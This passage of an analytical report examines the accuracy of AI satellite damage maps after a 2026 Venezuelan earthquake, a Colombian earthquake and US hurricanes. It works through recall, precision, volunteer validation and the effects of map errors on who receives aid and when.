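In the same three towns, fAIr assessed 48,291 buildings and marked 6,741, or 14%, as damaged. The closeness of this share to Microsoft's doesn't show that the two maps agree. Microsoft's area held about 24,000 more buildings, and Microsoft took its footprints from Overture, while fAIr drew its own. Microsoft also used a single category for damage. If fAIr's minor damage is left out, its share falls from 14% to 3%, about a quarter of Microsoft's. Two maps with identical shares could still mark different houses, as the comparison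 of health facilities in Türkiye showed.

Where two scenes overlapped, Microsoft's lab merged the duplicate results and recorded any disagreement as uncertainty about that building. A building that looks damaged from one angle and intact from another deserves a closer look, but recording these disagreements doesn't replace an error rate. Robinson and colleagues give recall and precision for their maps of Jamaica and Madagascar but not for Venezuela.

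They also do not name the organisations that used the Venezuelan map. Catholic Relief Services and Caritas Venezuela were working in La Guaira. According to Local 10 (2026), they aimed to provide food for young children and for pregnant and nursing women, water and sanitation, and vouchers for families in need. A damage map might help a charity choose which neighbourhoods to visit first, but it does not show where young children live or whether the water is running. Neither source describes the two charities using HASTE.

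### Combining maps on a grid

HOT warns that its results for single buildings are only advisory and that the grid is more reliable. HOT is also more confident in a result when sources agree. To see why this can work, suppose a town has 1,000 grid cells, 100 of which contain damage. Each of two maps flags 60% of the cells with damage and 5% of the others, and their errors are independent.

| Flagged by | Cells with damage | Cells without damage |
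|---|---|---|
| Both maps | 36 | 2 |
| Only one map | 48 | 86 |
| Neither map | 16 | 812 |

About 19 in 20 of the cells that both maps flag are damaged, compared with just over a third of the cells that only one flags. A small search team could therefore start with the cells that both maps flag, although these include only 36 of the 100 damaged cells.

Real maps are unlikely to make independent mistakes. HOT and Microsoft both used overhead images from Vantor and Planet, so neither could see a crushed ground floor beneath a sound roof. If the two imaginary maps missed exactly the same cells, both would miss 40 of the damaged cells instead of 16, and their agreement would be much weaker evidence that they were right.

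HOT also had no second map for most of the buildings. Microsoft's map covered only three of HOT's six areas. Caracas, which has 71% of the buildings, had marks only from fAIr because the radar map by Scher and Van Den Hoek showed no damage there.

The cells HOT used to combine the maps are also small. Each is roughly 50 metres across and covers about 2,150 square metres, so it may hold only a few houses. The cells in the Türkiye study were nearly 60 times larger, so errors in individual buildings had far more chance to cancel out. If a single marked building is enough to flag a cell, the errors are not averaged at all.

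### What the volunteers checked

HOT then asked volunteers to check the flagged cells in MapSwipe, an app for judging satellite images. In four days, 600 people took part, according to HOT's slides *Role of GeoAI in Damage Assessment for Disaster Response*. Several volunteers saw each cell and answered "damaged" or "not sure", according to HOT's *Validated damage areas*. If more than half answered "damaged", HOT recorded the damage as confirmed. Otherwise the cell stayed "uncertain".

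Volunteers saw only cells that fAIr, Microsoft's map or both had flagged. In the imaginary town, they would see 172 of the 1,000 cells. Suppose they confirm 90% of the flagged cells that contain damage and wrongly confirm 10% of those that don't.

| | Cells with damage | Cells without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to volunteers | 84 | 88 |
| Confirmed | 76 | 9 |
| Left uncertain | 8 | 79 |
| Never shown | 16 | 812 |

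The check removes most of the false marks, and precision rises from 49% to about 90%. Recall falls from 84% to 76%, because the volunteers reject some real damage and have no chance to add any. However careful they are, they cannot raise recall, since

final recall = recall of the combined AI maps × share of correctly flagged cells that volunteers confirm

and the last term can't exceed one. If the models missed an entire street, no volunteer would have seen it.

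HOT could have estimated the missed damage by mixing a random sample of unflagged cells into the ones it showed volunteers. In the example, about 2% of the unflagged cells contain damage, so a sample of 100 would include only about two damaged cells and give a rough estimate. A sample of 1,000 would give a better one, and 600 volunteers may have been able to check that many.

Volunteers could not answer "undamaged", and HOT counts anyone who did not mark damage as "not sure". A cell where everyone saw sound roofs therefore gets the same "uncertain" verdict as one where haze hid the roofs. Relief workers should not read "uncertain" as "safe", and researchers cannot calculate from the verdicts alone how many of the models' flags were false.

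Majority voting also favours obvious damage. If three volunteers vote independently and each has an 80% chance of recognising a collapsed roof, a majority will confirm it 90% of the time. The figure is only 35% for a cracked roof that each has a 40% chance of recognising. Adding a fourth volunteer makes confirmation harder, because a two-two split counts as uncertain, and the figure for the collapsed roof falls to 82%. HOT acknowledges in its slides that several people can be wrong together and that decisions are hard when votes conflict.

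Confirmation means only that most volunteers saw damage somewhere in the cell. They did not identify the damaged building or grade the damage. A model might flag a cell because of a shadow on one house, and the volunteers might confirm it because of rubble next door.

On 2 July, HOT listed only La Guaira, which has 8% of the buildings in its six areas, as checked by volunteers. Three other areas, including Caracas, were in progress. The format of HOT's later file of verdicts allows for eight areas. The file records every vote, so anyone with the data can calculate the share of cells confirmed, which HOT's explanation of the method does not give. The explanation also includes a workflow for checking damage in the field, but no results. According to the slides, remote checks give the full picture only when combined with field data.

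The label on such a map can suggest a more thorough check than was done. *Earthquake in Venezuela* (2026), a page from the International Charter Space and Major Disasters, through which space agencies share images after disasters, lists HOT among its contributors and offers a product titled "AI generated, Human validated building damages". If this is HOT's map, people looked for damage only where a model had already found some, though someone who downloaded it could reasonably assume they had searched the whole area.

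### Damage hidden from above in Caracas

HOT describes its Caracas map as a screening aid for human review, because much of the damage there was inside buildings or in weak lower storeys. Engineers call these soft storeys. They are much less stiff or strong than the floors above, often because they have open parking or shop fronts instead of solid walls. In an earthquake, a soft storey can collapse while the floors above stay intact. The roof then sits one storey lower but may look unchanged from above.

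Shadows are one clue to a lost storey. With the sun 60 degrees above the horizon, a building that drops by three metres casts a shadow about 1.7 metres shorter, or five pixels in the Caracas image. But shadows also change with the date and time of day, so a model comparing two images would have to tell whether the building or the sun's position had changed, which it would have had little chance to learn from xBD.

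The World Bank found that mid-rise and high-rise apartment blocks whose floors fell on top of one another caused the most deaths, especially in La Guaira. A map that counts buildings gives one of these blocks the same weight as a shed, so it can show nearly all the damaged buildings in a town and still miss the places where the most people died.

The World Bank cites UNICEF's report that 432 schools in the Distrito Capital, about 34% of the total, were damaged, and assessments that found damage at 13 health facilities. These reports show that the small number of damage marks on an overhead map of Caracas was weak evidence of safety. They cannot be used to calculate an error rate for HOT's map, because cracked plaster in a classroom and a collapsed wall might both count as damage.

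### UNDP's estimate of the cost

UNDP needed a national total more than a list of buildings. Its RAPIDA system combines seismic models, satellite images and population data. On 26 June, two days after the earthquakes, UNDP (2026) published a first estimate of $6.7 billion in direct physical damage, about 6% of Venezuela's economic output. The estimate ranged from $4.7 billion to $8.7 billion and excluded infrastructure.

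RAPIDA includes AI that detects damage, but the first estimate probably depended more on the seismic model. UNDP carried out the work in the hours after the earthquakes and said that more satellite analysis would follow as clearer images arrived. HOT's images of Caracas and La Guaira date from 26 June, the day the estimate came out. Models of this kind generally calculate, for each area,

damage = value of the buildings × share of that value lost at the local level of shaking

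and add up the results. They can produce a figure before anyone has seen a damaged roof.

The World Bank's later estimate was much higher:

| | UNDP, 26 June | World Bank, data to 13 July |
|---|---|---|
| Damage without infrastructure | $6.7 billion ($4.7–8.7 billion) | $14.3 billion |
| Infrastructure | not included | $5.2 billion |
| Total | not estimated | $19.6 billion |

The World Bank's figure for homes alone, $9.3 billion, is above the top of UNDP's range, so leaving out infrastructure cannot explain the gap. The Bank's figure also comes from a model, though its staff adjusted it using nearly three weeks of damage reports and satellite assessments. The Bank mentions other modelled estimates from $6 billion to $37 billion, and attributes such differences to what each model includes, how far its makers check it against reported damage, and which data they use.

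UNDP did not explain in its announcement how it calculated the range or how likely the true figure was to fall inside it. A range can cover uncertainty in the inputs, such as the strength of the shaking, but leave out the possibility that the model is wrong. The government has since begun a fuller assessment of damage and needs that should show which estimate was closer.

Damage that satellites cannot see has a large effect on these totals. The Distrito Capital is the hardest place to assess from above, and a small error there changes the national total most. The World Bank estimates that the district lost $4.3 billion, or only about 2% of the value of what stands there. If the true share were 1%, the national total would fall by roughly $2 billion. In La Guaira state, where the loss was about 17%, an error of one percentage point would change the total by only about $300 million.

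On 29 June, UNDP estimated 1.2 million tonnes of rubble and warned that field inspectors had to validate the figure. *The power of data* (2026) reports that by mid-July, with sharper images and field checks, UNDP had raised the estimate by 75% to 2.1 million tonnes. The government used RAPIDA's results to choose priority municipalities, deploy engineers and plan where to put the debris. Drones then surveyed the priority areas in more detail.

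A rough map is good enough for this order of work because a drone or an engineer can correct it before anyone demolishes a building. But the drones flew over areas that RAPIDA had already ranked high, so they were more likely to correct an overestimate than to find a badly hit town that RAPIDA had ranked low. *Better crisis data, faster recovery* (Qehaja, 2026) says that the analysis helped separate buildings that were safe to occupy from those that needed repairs, and that drone surveys, engineering inspections and field information refined the picture. A decision about whether a building was safe would have to depend mainly on the inspections.

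### How radar detects damage

Radar satellites send microwave pulses towards the ground at an angle and record the echoes. Where a wall meets the street, the pulse bounces off both and returns strongly to the satellite. If the wall falls, this corner disappears and the rubble scatters the pulse in many directions. This usually makes the echo weaker or stronger.

Analysts can look for damage in the strength of the echo or in its coherence. Coherence measures how closely the fine pattern of echoes from a small patch of ground matches between two passes. It is near 1 if nothing has moved and near 0 if the pattern is completely different. A collapsed building lowers coherence, but so do growing plants, moved vehicles and construction.

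*Open Access Battle Damage Detection* (2024) uses the strength of the echo in images from Sentinel-1, Europe's free radar satellites. For each pixel, it compares the average echo before and after an attack with a standard statistical test:

t = (average after − average before) ÷ [s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s is the normal variation between images, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images before and after. A value of t far from zero means the change is large compared with the usual noise. On labelled buildings, the method had a ROC-AUC of 0.88 across Ukraine and 0.81 in Gaza, close to the scores of methods that use deep learning and much sharper images.

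An agency responding to an earthquake cannot assume it will do as well. In a long war, analysts can average many images taken after an attack, but in the first hours after an earthquake they have only one. With 20 images before and 20 after, the square root is 0.32. With 20 before and one after, it is 1.02, so the same change in the echo gives a t value about a third as large. Analysts must then either miss more damage or lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

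### Why pixel size matters for small houses

Sentinel-1 images usually have pixels 10 metres wide, which cover 100 square metres each. An apartment block 20 metres square can fill four of them. A house five metres square fills a quarter of one, and the yard, the street and the neighbours supply the rest of the echo. As a rough guide,

change in the pixel = share of the echo that comes from the house × change in the echo from the house

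If a collapse halves a building's echo, the pixels filled by the apartment block lose about half their strength, while the small house's pixel loses only about an eighth. A change that small can easily be lost in the ordinary graininess of a radar image. The real difference may be larger, because the satellite's resolution is coarser than the pixel spacing in at least one direction.

Building footprints can hide this limit because software can attach a radar value to every outline on a map, however small. If four houses share a pixel, they all get much the same value, so when one collapses, the map may mark all four as damaged or none. A statement that radar "assessed" a given number of buildings does not mean the satellite could distinguish them.

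*The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* presents these coarser images as a complement to sharp ones, which are often unavailable. Sharper radar would help with small houses, but classifiers missed most isolated damaged buildings even in BRIGHT's much more detailed radar images.

Radar can also miss damage because its beam arrives at an angle, so a tall building can block it from reaching the ruins behind. UN-SPIDER, the UN programme that helps countries use satellite data in disasters, reports an analysis of the Venezuelan city of Valencia in *Supporting the International Response*. According to the analysis, apparently low damage in the city centre might conceal severe damage, because of radar masking over rubble.

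### Three maps of Caracas

The radar map by Scher and Van Den Hoek covers the coastal towns of La Guaira state, but HOT lists the map's result for Caracas as "assessed, none detected". Wuhan University also mapped part of Caracas, using sharp optical images, and UN-SPIDER published the university's totals.

| Map | Buildings assessed | Marked as damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, Scher and Van Den Hoek | not given | none |
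| HOT's fAIr | 157,252 | 13,827 (8.8%) |
| Wuhan University | 8,505 | 2,194 (26%) |

Wuhan University's map covers a much smaller area, which may have been among the worst hit, so it does not prove that fAIr missed damage elsewhere. Schools and health facilities in the Distrito Capital were damaged, so the radar result of "none detected" can only mean that no change in the signal passed the researchers' threshold. Cracked walls and failed lower storeys may change a coarse radar pixel very little, especially when the damaged buildings stand among intact ones.

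HOT calls the radar map experimental and kept it out of the layer that volunteers checked, because people cannot confirm a change in radar by looking at a photograph. This was a sensible way to avoid meaningless votes, but it also meant that volunteers never saw damage that only radar had detected. Radar captures the ground from the side, so it might sometimes detect a fallen façade that an overhead camera misses, and HOT's check could not have confirmed it.

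### The World Food Programme's map of Colombia

In August 2026, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck Colombia. The World Food Programme (WFP) used Augmented Building Damage Assessment (ABDA), which compares Sentinel-1 radar observations from before and after a disaster and matches the results to building footprints. WFP (2026) reports that ABDA assessed 2.1 million buildings across 150,000 square kilometres in under five hours, for less than $20.

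The speed and price are an advance for an agency that would otherwise wait days for cloud to clear or for an outside supplier to deliver a map. But the speed was partly luck, because a satellite happened to be passing over, and each Sentinel-1 satellite repeats its track only every 12 days. It is also unclear from WFP's account whether the five hours began with the earthquake or with the arrival of the image.

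In the city of Pereira, ABDA marked 8,918 of 81,266 buildings, or 11%. WFP calls these buildings damaged in a caption, but elsewhere on the same page it describes the system as detecting "possible building damage". The more cautious wording is better because the page includes no recall or precision figures and no comparison with field inspections. WFP says the map helped teams decide where to carry out assessments, but not whether those teams found the damage it had marked.

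Without error rates, the number of buildings marked as damaged is a poor measure of the actual damage. The table shows three hypothetical detectors, each with a recall of 60%, that would all have marked 8,918 buildings in Pereira.

| Specificity | Buildings really damaged | Damaged, per 100 marked |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | about 11,400 | 76 |
| 95% | about 8,800 | 59 |
| 90% | about 1,600 | 11 |

A detector with a specificity of 89% would have marked about as many buildings if the earthquake had damaged none at all.

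These results don't show that ABDA is more sensitive than the radar method that found nothing in Caracas. Both used Sentinel-1 and produced results soon after a large earthquake, but the buildings and the shaking differed between the two cities, and the teams may have set very different thresholds. A low threshold could produce thousands of false marks in Pereira, and a high one could hide real damage in Caracas. The ROC-AUC scores from Ukraine and Gaza can't show which method is more sensitive either, because they belong to another method.

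Inspectors could resolve much of this uncertainty by visiting 100 randomly chosen buildings in Pereira that ABDA marked as damaged. They would expect to find about 76 damaged if the first row of the table is right, and about 11 if the last row is. To learn how many damaged buildings ABDA missed, they would also have to visit some unmarked ones.

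## How map errors change who receives aid

Relief agencies mostly use damage maps to decide where to look, but GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people money without conditions, used them to help choose recipients after Hurricane Ian in 2022 and Hurricane Helene in 2024. Its American hurricane programmes appear to be the best-documented case of an AI damage map influencing who received aid.

### Hurricane Ian: from damage map to bank account

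GiveDirectly describes how it chose recipients after Ian struck Florida:

1. People labelled about 500 buildings in aerial photographs as damaged or undamaged. SKAI, the Google model behind one of the Türkiye maps, learned from these labels and predicted damage for hundreds of thousands of other buildings.
2. Delphi, a mapping tool that Google staff helped to build, combined the predictions with official data on income and food stamps.
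3. GiveDirectly selected areas where poverty and damage were both high. It worked with census block groups, which usually contain between 600 and 3,000 people, and ran the programme in 386 of them.
4. Propel, a company whose app helps people manage food stamps, invited its users in those areas to enrol.

Enrolling with GiveDirectly in 2022 took about three minutes, and more than 90% of recipients had their $700 within a day. Nobody had to prove that a storm had damaged their home. After two hurricanes in 2017, GiveDirectly enrolled people in person and took seven months to find and pay 6,363 recipients. In 2022 it paid 4,748 households within weeks. According to GiveDirectly's *Hurricanes Ian and Fiona (2022)*, 3,050 of them were in the Hurricane Ian programme and 1,698 were in the Hurricane Fiona programme in Puerto Rico.

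The map helped choose areas rather than individual houses, so a family in a selected area could receive money even if its roof was sound. Families outside those areas could not, even if they had lost their roofs.

Many poor families inside the selected areas missed out too. GiveDirectly acknowledges that it left out people without smartphones and undocumented immigrants, who cannot get most government benefits. *AI is being used to send some households impacted by Helene and Milton…* (Angueira, 2024) reports that the app served only 5 million of the 22 million households on food stamps. Some people thought their invitation was a scam. *Using Algorithms to Deliver Disaster Aid* (Communications of the ACM) reports that fewer than 200 of 700 people accepted in a test in Puerto Rico.

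The share of food-stamp households that a programme like this can pay is roughly

share living in selected areas × share using the app × share who accept

With a perfect map, the first term would be 1 for the worst-hit areas. The programme would still pay fewer than 7% of food-stamp households there if app use matched the national figure and acceptance matched the Puerto Rican rate. Acceptance in Florida may have been much higher, but more than three quarters of these households would still be left out because they don't use the app.

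### Hurricane Helene and its evaluation

GiveDirectly used SKAI and Propel again after Helene, which caused floods and landslides in the mountains of western North Carolina. GiveDirectly's *Cash Relief for Hurricane Survivors* (2024) says that 985 families affected by Helene or Hurricane Milton received the first payments on 25 October, about four weeks after Helene.

The charity then hired researchers at Appalachian State University to evaluate its work in North Carolina. *Cash as Recovery* (Hamilton, Stith and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,462 households received $1,000 each between October and December 2024. To qualify, people had to use the app and live in a block group that GiveDirectly had classified as "high damage". Most of these areas were in Buncombe County, which includes Asheville.

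In June 2025, another 639 households received $2,200 each. This time GiveDirectly opened the programme to app users throughout five rural counties to give badly hit rural areas fairer access. The table shows where respondents to the researchers' final survey lived.

| County | First round | Second round | Target of second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buncombe | 39% | 2% | no |
| McDowell | 8% | 20% | yes |
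| Mitchell | 4% | 18% | yes |
| Madison | 3% | 14% | yes |
| Yancey | 3% | 13% | yes |
| Avery | 3% | 9% | yes |
| Burke | 6% | 20% | no |

Hamilton and colleagues also ranked counties by poverty, power cuts and landslides, and found Buncombe, Yancey and Henderson most in need. Yancey supplied only 3% of first-round respondents, but Buncombe has about 15 times as many residents, so the two counties were about equally represented relative to population. Yancey's small share therefore doesn't show that the damage map missed it. Only a fifth of first-round recipients answered the survey, so the figures for small counties are rough.

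The evaluation cannot show whether the map was accurate, because the researchers surveyed only people who received money. A wrecked neighbourhood that GiveDirectly failed to select would not appear in their data. GiveDirectly does not report the map's recall or precision in its accounts of either hurricane.

The survey shows that aid can be misdirected even without a damage map. Eligibility in the second round depended on county, yet a fifth of that round's respondents lived in Burke County, which GiveDirectly had not targeted. The researchers suspect that the emphasis on speed led to less careful checking.

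Recipients also had needs that pictures of their roofs could not show. Some went without power for up to 45 days. Among first-round respondents, 36% had worked full time before the storm, and 23% did when the researchers surveyed them in August 2025. One person spent the money on epilepsy medication and a hotel room.

### How a cut-off can exclude a whole neighbourhood

Delphi lets an agency set a minimum level of damage. For instance, it can list only areas where at least half the properties are damaged, according to Freethink's *Getting disaster relief to the people who need it most*. Whether an area passes depends on

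share marked = recall × share damaged + (1 − specificity) × share undamaged

Suppose a storm damages 60% of the homes in each of two neighbourhoods, and the map's specificity is 0.95 in both. If recall is 0.90 in the first, the map marks 56% of its homes as damaged and the neighbourhood qualifies. If recall is 0.70 in the second, perhaps because the roofs are unfamiliar to the model, the map marks only 44% and nobody there receives an invitation, including the families whose damaged homes were marked correctly.

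In the first neighbourhood, the map's individual misses do no harm, because everyone in a selected area can enrol. Selecting by area protects people from scattered errors but magnifies errors that affect a whole neighbourhood. It also works badly for isolated damage, as do the area averages in Türkiye.

### Dividing 1,000 shelter kits between two towns

Map errors also matter when an agency divides a fixed stock of supplies. In a hypothetical case, a storm has damaged 1,000 homes in each of two towns, and the agency has 1,000 shelter kits.

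| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged homes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Damaged homes marked | 900 | 450 |
| Intact homes marked | 225 | 50 |
| All marked homes | 1,125 | 500 |
| Kits in proportion to marked homes | 692 | 308 |
| Kits after correction | 500 | 500 |

If the agency divides the kits by marked homes, Town A gets more than twice as many as Town B for the same amount of damage. Town B's map looks trustworthy because its precision is high (nine in ten marked homes are damaged), but it misses more than half the damaged homes.

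The correction is

estimated damaged homes = marked homes × precision ÷ recall

which gives 1,125 × 0.80 ÷ 0.90 = 1,000 for Town A and 500 × 0.90 ÷ 0.45 = 1,000 for Town B.

The agency needs a separate validation sample in each town to do this. If it pools the two towns, it will find a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.675, and will estimate 1,385 damaged homes in Town A and 615 in Town B. The total of 2,000 is right, but the kits still split 692 to 308, because multiplying both counts by the same number doesn't change their ratio. A single national error rate has the same problem. Robinson and colleagues found that recall ranged from 76% to 96% across three areas in Jamaica, so the problem can arise in practice, though the gap there was smaller than in this example.

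A small sample in each town is better than none. Suppose each town has 5,000 buildings, and analysts check 100 marked and 100 unmarked ones in each. The 95% margin of error is about 146 damaged homes in Town A and 287 in Town B, where more of the unmarked buildings are damaged. If the estimate for Town B fell at the bottom of its range, at 713 homes, and the estimate for Town A was exactly 1,000, Town B would still receive 416 kits instead of 308.

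The correction can still miss damaged homes. If analysts label the samples from the same image and a fifth of Town B's damage is invisible from above, they will estimate 800 damaged homes there and send 444 kits. They will also undercount if Town B has more homes that are hidden by cloud or too small for the map to include.

An equal split between towns can still leave households with unequal chances of getting aid. If aid workers deliver kits only to marked homes, Town B has a kit for every marked home, but the 550 damaged homes that the map missed get nothing. To reach those households, the agency would have to reserve some kits for people who request them.

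### Equal error rates do not guarantee equal aid

Inness (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, applies equalised odds, a common definition of fairness, to damage detection. A model meets this definition if damaged homes are equally likely to be missed in every group, and undamaged homes are equally likely to be wrongly marked as damaged. The model fails this test across towns A and B because it detects twice the share of damaged homes in one as in the other.

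A map can have the same recall and specificity in two towns and still distort how aid is divided between them. In the earlier example, the map marked 200 homes as damaged in a town with 200 damaged homes, and 65 in a town with 20. If an agency divided supplies by these marks, the less damaged town would get 25% of the supplies for 9% of the damage. Equal error rates are a reasonable goal for model builders, but the agency still has to correct the counts before using them to divide aid.

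Inness also explains how a model can do badly for a minority without anyone noticing. Suppose 5% of damaged homes are metal-roofed huts and the rest are ordinary houses. A model that finds 90% of the damaged houses and none of the damaged huts has an overall recall of 85.5%, which looks respectable. Training optimizes average performance, so it does little to correct errors on the huts.

### Audits of poverty maps

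Researchers have tested for this kind of bias mainly in satellite maps of poverty. In *Under the Radar*, Kondmann and Zhu (2021) trained two models to predict poverty and access to electricity in Indian villages from each village's location and brightness at night. They tested whether the models made different errors for scheduled castes and scheduled tribes, two groups that have long faced discrimination.

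They paired each village that had an above-median share of people from one of these groups with a village that had a lower share but nearly the same location, population, poverty and electricity. An unbiased model should make the same average error in both sets of villages. The table shows the difference in average error, in percentage points, for the linear model and a more flexible random forest.

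| Villages with a high share of | Predicted poverty | Predicted electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled tribes | 1.1 and 1.2 higher | 1.3 and 0.9 lower |
| Scheduled castes | 0.3 and 0.4 lower | 0.3 and 0.1 higher |

An aid programme based on these poverty maps would slightly favour villages with many people from scheduled tribes and slightly neglect those with many from scheduled castes. Kondmann and Zhu suggest that villages with many people from scheduled tribes receive less public investment in lighting, and that light from brighter neighbours spills over into villages with many people from scheduled castes. They tested neither explanation.

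The differences are small. The average poverty rate was 35%, and the models explained only 19% and 32% of the variation between villages, so ordinary error would usually matter far more to a given village. The reference poverty figures were estimated from what households owned, and bias in those estimates could explain part of the result. But the study shows that a model can treat social groups differently even without data on who lives where.

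Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, simulated who would receive aid. They trained models in ten countries using MOSAIKS, the same type of image features that HASTE uses by default. Each simulated programme gave aid to the fifth of regions that the model predicted to be poorest, and the researchers compared this selection with survey data.

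The programmes found between 54% and 71% of the poorest regions when they chose from a whole country, 38% to 73% when they chose only among rural regions, and 46% to 65% when they chose only among urban regions. Much of the models' apparent skill came from distinguishing towns from countryside. That distinction helps when rural areas are poorer, but it doesn't help identify the poorest villages or parts of a city.

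In eight countries, the share of aid going to rural areas was 1 to 5 percentage points lower than it would have been with the survey data. Aiken and colleagues say this is mainly because the models tend to predict values close to the average, which makes the poorest places look less poor than they are. In the Philippines and the United States, the rural share was 2 to 3 points too high, probably because the models rated built-up areas as wealthy and missed poor people in cities.

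The researchers then tried two corrections. One shifted the predictions to match the survey's urban and rural averages. This helped in most countries but could make things worse in the Philippines and the United States, where it moved still more aid to rural areas. The other gave urban and rural regions separate cut-offs, based on the share of poor regions in each group. This brought the division of aid close to the correct one everywhere, but only when the researchers knew which regions were urban. When they had to guess this from the satellite images, neither correction reliably helped. An agency dividing shelter kits has much the same problem, because it cannot correct for a difference between towns without separate information about each.

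Adapting a model to new places can also help some places more than others. *Segmenting Across Places* (2022) studied land cover maps of nine urban and nine rural districts. Methods that adapt a model using only unlabelled images worked better for urban districts and widened the gaps in performance. Nobody seems to have checked whether similar methods have the same effect on damage maps.

An agency cannot use any of these results to determine which groups a damage map will miss. GiveDirectly used official poverty data instead of a satellite estimate, so its programmes avoided the errors described in the poverty studies, but not errors in the damage map.

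### Nobody appears to have audited a damage map by income or tenure

No published audit appears to compare a damage map's recall and precision for rich and poor households, owners and renters, or formal and informal settlements. The closest work examines the data used to make such maps.

*Auditing geospatial datasets for biases*, which examined building footprints in Tanzania and the Philippines, found the largest inequality between urban and rural areas in the chance that a real building appeared in the data. Across countries, the error did not rise or fall steadily with income. *Global Building Area Estimation Products* found that Overture, a source of footprints for HASTE, underestimated building area by 13% in high-income countries, 35% in upper-middle-income countries and 24% in low-income countries, but overestimated it by 18% in lower-middle-income countries.

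*From Bias to Accountability* (2025) cites a case from pre-disaster risk assessment in which labeling all walls as either brick or concrete misclassified 26% of houses. Such errors could distort estimates of flood risk and deny aid to people in other types of housing.

Studies that use damage maps to measure inequality cannot replace an audit. *A Disparate Disaster*, by Salim, Qiang and colleagues, used a NASA damage map to study how damage from Hurricane Ian was related to social and economic conditions. If a map's recall varies with income, this kind of study cannot separate differences in damage from differences in recall. Suppose a storm damages 20% of homes in both a rich and a poor district, and the map's recall is 0.90 in the rich one and 0.60 in the poor one. If there are no false marks, the map shows 18% damage in the rich district and 12% in the poor one, and a researcher could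 conclude that the poor district had less damage.

An audit can be difficult because it requires many inspected homes. Researchers would need about 290 truly damaged homes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a recall of 0.80 for owners and 0.70 for renters. The Türkiye study of health facilities included only seven damaged facilities. Jamaica's household survey after Hurricane Melissa recorded the locations of tens of thousands of damaged homes, which would be more than enough if researchers could link them to income or tenure. Inness suggests auditing models in this way on past disasters before relying on them in a new one.

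### Delay and exclusion

A household that a map misses may receive aid late or not at all, depending mostly on the programme's rules.

Suppose inspectors in Town B can visit 100 of its 5,000 buildings a week and deliver a kit wherever they find damage. Without a map, they visit buildings in random order, and a damaged home waits 25 weeks on average. With the map, they visit the 500 marked buildings first, then the rest.

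| | Average wait without the map | Average wait with the map |
|---|---|---|
| 450 damaged homes that the map marks | 25 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| 550 damaged homes that the map misses | 25 weeks | 27.5 weeks |

Even with this poor map, nearly half the damaged homes get help about five months sooner, and the others wait only two and a half weeks longer. But if the inspectors stop after the marked buildings, because the money has run out or because they believe the map is complete, the same errors leave the 550 missed homes with no help.

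In Jamaica, a repair grant depended on a visit from a government assessor, so an error in an AI map could not disqualify anyone. GiveDirectly's first round after Helene was stricter. Propel says the form in its app is the only way to apply and that it cannot respond to individual requests, so a family in an area GiveDirectly had not selected had no way to correct the mistake.

Such a family could still apply to FEMA, the federal disaster agency. By 24 October 2024, FEMA had given its basic payment of about $750 to more than 693,000 households in the states hit by Helene and Milton, according to Angueira. But some people whom Hamilton and colleagues interviewed said that FEMA had rejected them or left them waiting for months.

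Some rural families excluded from GiveDirectly's first round of aid received money in a second round, almost eight months after the first payments. Just before the second round, 47% of its respondents reported leaking roofs or structural cracks, compared with 28–29% of low-income households surveyed in the region before the storm. The two surveys covered different people, but the gap suggests that many homes outside the first round still needed repairs.

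Hamilton and colleagues found no clear differences in finances, housing, food or stress between the two groups in August 2025. This does not show that the delay was harmless, because the second group received more than twice as much money and received it more recently. Some people in that group said the money was more useful after other help had run out. But an eight-month delay is much the same as exclusion for someone who needs medicine or a safe place to sleep.

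Delay also harms some people more than others. Property owners in poor neighbourhoods often lack insurance and are much less likely to rebuild, according to research described by Stanford University (2025). An insured owner may be able to start repairs before aid arrives, while an uninsured one may have to live under a leaking roof. If a map misses the same number of damaged homes in a rich and a poor district, the harm is probably greater in the poor one.

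### Comparing the map with the realistic alternative

These errors matter less if the other ways of choosing recipients are worse. After Hurricane Harvey in 2017, GiveDirectly relied on news coverage and word of mouth, which led it to Houston. Freethink reports that it largely overlooked the nearby city of Port Arthur, where 60% of the people hit hardest lived. That percentage seems far too high for a city of about 55,000 people, but it is plausible that GiveDirectly overlooked a badly hit city. Reporters and relief workers go to places they can reach and have heard of, whereas an aircraft photographs every street along its path.

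GiveDirectly's humanitarian director said Delphi would have prevented the mistake, but nobody appears to have tested this by running the tool on images from Harvey. Even if Delphi had selected Port Arthur, residents without the app could not have received money through the system GiveDirectly used later.

Disaster Recovery Journal's *Why Emergency Management’s AI Adoption Needs Equity Auditing Requirements* argues that official damage assessments have been less thorough in communities with little political or economic power, and that FEMA's aid has consistently served renters, people who don't speak English and residents of manufactured homes less well. It cites research by Howell and Elliott that found disaster aid in the United States had widened gaps in wealth, even between households with similar damage. If official assessments are uneven in this way, an auditor who checks an AI map against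 them will miss some of the map's bias, because a damaged home that both the map and the inspectors missed would count as a correct result.

Volunteer mapping does not solve the problem either. *Unbox Responsible GeoAI* (2026) warns that the surge in data after a disaster does not make the data more representative, and that elderly and poor people can still be missing from it.

Direct comparisons between AI maps and manual work are rare and sometimes confusing. Communications of the ACM repeats a company claim that SKAI was "80% more accurate than manual assessments" in Beirut and Fiji. Taken literally, this would mean the manual assessments were less than 56% accurate, since SKAI's accuracy could not exceed 100%. The company may have meant something else, such as that SKAI was 80% accurate.

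During the COVID-19 pandemic, a cash programme in Togo used mobile phone data to find poor people. Researchers compared this method with the options the government was considering, such as paying everyone in the poorest districts. The phone-based method reduced the number of eligible people left out by 8–14%, according to Communications of the ACM. A similar comparison would be useful for damage maps. An agency could choose recipients both from the map and by its usual method, then visit a random sample of homes across the whole disaster area to see which method had missed more people in need.

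Such a study should also check whom each method misses. Relief workers who follow the roads may overlook remote villages, and a classifier may miss crowded settlements or mud-brick houses near the road. An agency that uses both methods could reach more people than it would with either alone. But if several agencies rely on the same map, they will tend to miss the same places. Agencies can partly correct for this by looking for places that have received little aid. According to GiveDirectly's *Donate to Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa*, the charity chose five communities in St. Elizabeth because they were poor, had suffered storm damage and had received little other help.

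## Human checks, published uncertainty and the rules for humanitarian maps

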